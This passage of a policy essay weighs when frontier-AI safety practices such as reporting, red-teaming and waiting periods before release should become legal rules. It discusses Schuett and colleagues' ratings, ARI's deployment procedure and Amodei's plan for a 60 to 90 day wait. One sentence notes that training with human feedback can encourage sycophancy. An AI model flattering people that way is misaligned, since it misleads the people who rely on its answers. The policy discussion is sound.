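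Predicting misuse seems to belong to the first type. A frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding systems, and methods for anticipating how people will misuse it are still immature. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Documentation looks closer to the third type. Developers have long published model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits, but Ziosi and colleagues find that adoption is uneven.

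#### The practices that are nearest

Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine practices that the UK government had listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They stress that their ratings are uncertain.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on models and sharing information | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
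| Handling reports of vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have run such schemes for years |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards to adapt, though watermarks remain unreliable |
| Security, including protection of weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but the details differ between systems |
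| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards each ability requires |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) | Abstract | The best way to draw out a model's abilities differs between models |
| Research on risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | The most effective techniques keep changing |
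| Controls on training data | Abstract | Nobody knows all the ways in which a dataset can be dangerous |

Reporting and the handling of ordinary software vulnerabilities are the two practices closest to being codified. A rule for vulnerabilities could copy established programmes, in which the company promises not to punish people who report flaws in good faith, states what it is looking for and what it will pay, and lets them publish after a set number of days. The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The same rule would work badly for a jailbreak, because the company may not know how to fix it and publication could help attackers.

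Most of the practices that decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release are in the abstract group. A developer could follow every rule that was ready to write and still not know whether to release the model. A year later, the EU code similarly set fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents but left testing duties open-ended.

### Laws and proposals in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best-known American laws on frontier AI, and Illinois has passed one too. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several recent state laws require companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic supported these laws but now considers transparency alone insufficient.

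The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects more fundamentally, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. If so, the state laws have codified reporting, one of the easiest parts, without adding the broad duty of safety that Schuett and colleagues wanted governments to impose first.

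ARI wants Congress to take a "rules-based approach" to controlling deployment. It describes a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a deployment, rather than a list of technical requirements. The government could use this procedure when a developer breaks clear standards or when a model poses a substantial risk to public safety. In the second case, someone would still have to argue about whether the particular model was that dangerous.

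A written procedure would improve on what happened in June 2026. By ARI's account, the federal government in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which amounted to licensing without a licensing law. Under ARI's plan, the government would set the final standards, with advice from developers. It would also check compliance itself at first, because no independent market for such checks exists yet.

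#### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 contains the most specific number, a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports that developers would have to wait that long before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before using it to build its successor.

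This rule partly avoids the measurement problem, because people can check that 60 days have passed without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. But someone still has to decide whether the model is "much more capable", and Anthropic has not defined the similar phrase in its own policy. A qualified agency could also extend the period, so 60 days is a minimum.

Amodei would leave much of the rest to judgement:

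| | Fixed in writing | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, as Anthropic and ARI describe them | Companies must describe and publish their safety practices | Whether the practices are adequate |
| ARI's conditions | The government has the final say on standards and follows a set procedure to stop a deployment | What the standards contain and which risks are "substantial" |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments whenever a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model; an initial waiting period | The capability thresholds, which an agency would set, and which risks are unacceptable |

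One example gives some evidence of how long the wait should be. METR published its review of Anthropic's section on automated research 83 days after the Risk Report came out, which suggests that 60 to 90 days is about right for a serious outside review. Anthropic currently sets itself a much shorter wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company bars a new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, again with an exception for safety work.

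Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a blunter rule, a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". The ban would be harder to codify than it sounds because it would depend on a test for uncontrollability, which is among the hardest things to measure.

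### The danger of codifying too early

Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2023 this would have looked like good practice. Now it would force companies to use a method that can encourage sycophancy, even though researchers have found signs that changing a model's internal representations may prevent harmful answers more effectively. A company with a better idea would have had to lobby for a change in the law before it could replace the required method. Developers invented many of the current safety methods, so writing those methods into law could slow work on better ones.

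Existing companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's plan because he thought frontier companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI development.

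Amodei's proposal partly addresses this, since it would apply only to frontier companies. A start-up would not have to comply until it reached the frontier, though that is also when it would begin to threaten the incumbents. Capture can also happen under broad principles, because they require regulators to work closely with companies and rely on their expertise. A regulator with a desk in a developer's office could easily come to see things as the developer does. Outsiders can at least read a written rule and object to it.

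### The danger of codifying too late

While governments wait, developers judge their own safety, often when a competitor is about to release something. ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. The clearest case is Anthropic, which withdrew its commitment to pause. Amodei himself now thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

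A company can also drop a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Diario TI notes that Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Companies could learn a lot from these experiments, but someone would then have to turn the successful ones into requirements. Companies have mixed interests in that happening, because a rule would bind their competitors, which they may want, but would also prevent them from dropping the measure themselves.

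The move to rules is the weakest part of the plan to start with principles. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to follow as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise, but they set no deadline and do not say who must decide when a practice is ready to become a rule. A developer who wants to delay a rule can nearly always point to some remaining uncertainty, and in AI that uncertainty will usually be real. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei offers his five elements as a minimum for legislation, but thezvi considers even the best of Anthropic's current practice "woefully inadequate". If thezvi is right, a regulator that waited for good practice to emerge and then codified it would make an inadequate level of safety compulsory.
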